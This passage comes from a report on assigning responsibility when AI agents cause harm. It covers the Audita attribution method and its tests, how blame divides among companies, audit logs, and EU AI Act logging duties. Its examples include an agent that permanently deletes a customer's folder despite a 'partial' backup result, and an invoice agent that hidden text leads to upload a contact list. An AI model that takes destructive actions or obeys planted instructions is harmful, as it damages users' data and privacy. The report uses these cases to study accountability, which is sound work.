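Here n is the number of replays of each version and α is the acceptable chance of a false report. With 100 replays of each and α = 5%, 2ε is about 30 percentage points. Suppose again that the invoice agent uploads the contact list in 38 of 100 runs with the hidden text and in none without it. The hidden text would count as a cause if the company had set δ at 8 points or less. If the agent had uploaded the list in only 25 of the 100 runs, the company would need more replays.

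### What the tests of Audita showed

Du and Chen first tested Audita on language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and collected 145 failures in three batches. In 138 of them, a solver that made a mistake shared responsibility with the aggregator that should have caught it, so naming only one agent would have been wrong.

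Each method's score is the distance between its grades and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the correct answers to the problems. The next best method, at 0.223, was the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages an agent's contribution over different combinations of agents. Methods that change one step at a time scored 0.408, and a language model asked to name the culprit scored 0.589.

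This comparison favours Audita because the researchers defined the correct grades using the same theory of causation and duties that Audita applies, and the other methods didn't use the duties. Without its duties, Audita also scored 0.408. With the smallest of the three models tested, the Shapley value was more accurate than Audita.

The researchers also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated factory robot accidents with patterns drawn from 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on the main accident types. This mostly shows that Audita applies its definitions correctly, since the simulation's answers follow from the same definitions.

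In 300 accidents for which nobody was to blame, Audita never named a culprit, but the language models always did, even though the question offered "none" as an answer. A company that asks a language model which agent was at fault should therefore expect a name even when no agent did anything wrong.

Du and Chen also forged entries in an unsigned copy of the records, which framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. The signed version gave the same verdict as before. In 600 further incidents, an attacker with a valid key made a rule-following agent an actual cause of harm, and Audita never found that agent culpable.

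Audita has no advantage when it can't replay an incident. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for ordinary language-model methods. The calculation also slows sharply as the number of possible causes grows. It took about one second with eight causes and a minute with 14, and each further cause roughly doubles the time, so 30 would take about 47 days. One run in the example fleet includes 50 actions, although the second step would rule out many of them.

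Du and Chen acknowledge that all the evidence comes from simulations and a small laboratory system. They offer Audita's findings as material for courts, insurers and regulators, who would still have to decide who is legally liable.

### Dividing responsibility among people and companies

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe accountability as needing identifiable actors, a way to question them and hold them responsible, and the possibility of consequences. An agent run can be identifiable, but nobody can question or penalise run 86000 after 14:23. Responsibility has to pass to the people and companies around it, and which of them should answer depends on why the message was false and why nothing stopped the deletion:

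| Party | What it controls | When it might have to answer for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request and any approvals | She approved deleting the folder without reading the warning |
| Deployer | Permissions, instructions and backups | It let an agent permanently delete files with no backup |
| Operator of the orchestrator | Which run gets which task and message | It delivered a message about a different folder |
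| Agent developer | The software around the model | The software cut the word "partial" from the tool's output |
| Model developer | The model and its updates | An unannounced update made the model misread status codes |
| Tool provider | The tool and what it reports | The tool reported a complete copy when the copy had failed |

Several of these parties may be at fault at once, and one company may have several roles. Pell's company is both the deployer and the operator of the orchestrator. The tool correctly returned "partial", so its provider has a good defence. If run 86000 received that result and ignored it, the model may have made an ordinary mistake, and the deployer would have to explain why one mistake was enough to destroy a customer's files.

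Record-keeping is divided in a similar way, because each party can record only what it controls. The agent's developer has to build in logging of inputs, tool calls, results and rejected plans. The deployer has to configure that logging for its own use, protect the logs and respond to alerts. Model developers can help by identifying their models reliably and announcing significant changes, and cloud platforms can tie an agent's credentials to the machine it runs on. The orchestrator handles handovers between runs, so its operator has to keep the records consistent across agents and companies.

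Technical records don't show who in a company accepted a risk. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording such decisions in the same tamper-evident log as technical events. Each approval, safeguard waiver or formal statement about compliance would have a named owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. Suppose the storage manager had signed a waiver letting the clean-up agent skip its archive check until 31 October because the archive was slow. The waiver would cover the deletion on 7 October, and the company would know whom to ask.

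When work involves several companies, each could publish a signed reference to its log entry, along with a few non-sensitive details. An auditor could then confirm that the entries match without reading the companies' private data. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program that records approvals and technical events together, but they present it as a demonstration and haven't tested it in a real investigation.

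Ojewale and colleagues' log mainly follows a model through training, approval and deployment. Nian and colleagues point out that it has no event types for an agent's tool calls or its delegation to sub-agents. It could show who approved version 14 of the invoice agent's instructions, but a company would need separate run records to find out what run 61650 did with them. Ojewale and colleagues say their log shows the order of events but not their causes. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The log quickly shows which version was in use and who approved it, but the bank still has to interview staff and analyse other records to find out why the customer got that advice.

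### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, with some exceptions for minor tasks. They also include AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws. Three provisions deal with logs:

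| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | In practice the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control |

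Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider and deployer must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, mainly data protection law, provides otherwise. Pell's company keeps its records for 180 days, which would be slightly too short because six months is 181 to 184 days.

The Act is in force, but the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, including the obligation to keep such records, which Du and Chen describe as already in force. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The list does not include answering questions about invoices or clearing out old folders, so the example fleet would probably have no duties under these articles. If the company used similar agents to filter job applications, the duties would probably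 apply.

A log could probably meet these duties without identifying a run. Article 12 requires the system to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify a run number or a delegation chain.

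A company might therefore record every filtered application under "svc-agents" for six months and argue that it had complied. A regulator could answer that Article 12 also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that 300 runs sharing one name don't provide it. This argument would be good if the runs had rejected applicants for different reasons, but the text doesn't settle the matter. It's also unclear whether the launch registry counts as one of the system's automatically generated logs. If it doesn't, these articles wouldn't stop the company from deleting it early.

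More detailed rules could come from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standards project on logging in AI systems. In 2025 it reached the draft stage, at which national standards bodies vote on the text. Companies can rely on an international standard to establish compliance with the AI Act only if the EU accepts it as a harmonised standard and publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal.

### Whether it matters which run acted

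Customer 1187 has little reason to care whether run 86000 or run 86100 was at fault. It gave its files to Pell's company, which chose to use agents, set their permissions and profited from their work. On this view, the deployer should be held responsible for whatever its agents do, much as an employer often has to pay for its employees' mistakes.

A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

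This rule also gives companies a good reason to limit what their agents can do. If customers had to identify the run that harmed them, a company could avoid paying by keeping poor logs. The case for making the deployer responsible for compensation is therefore strong, and it doesn't require per-run attribution. But the victim has to know who the deployer is. Hugging Face didn't know this for days after the July attack, when it needed a company name rather than a run number.

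Even if the deployer always pays, it still needs to contain the damage. Both runs had ended before anyone noticed the missing folder, but run 86000 may have approved other failed copies. Suppose it was one of 200 runs that each approved 20 copies that day. With a run number on each approval, the company can check run 86000's 20 copies first and restore any missing folders before the backups expire. Without run numbers, it has to check all 4,000. If it suspects that a run still in progress is at fault but can't tell which, it may have to stop the whole fleet, losing 6,000 runs an hour.

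Attribution also helps the company choose the right repair. Retraining staff wouldn't fix software that cuts off status messages, and a new model wouldn't help if the orchestrator delivers messages to the wrong run. In Du and Chen's simulated factory, one change guided by Audita's findings prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as one random change. This is a weak baseline, since an experienced engineer would presumably do better than a random change, but the result suggests that the findings pointed to causes worth fixing.

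Finally, people and companies may need to prove what they did and didn't authorise. If an agent deletes a folder using Ruth Pell's account, a record that names the run can protect her from an accusation that she did it herself. A delegation token can show that the storage manager authorised deleting only archived folders. If Pell's company pays customer 1187 and then tries to recover the money from the maker of the copying tool, the maker can point to the record showing that its tool reported a partial copy to run 86000.
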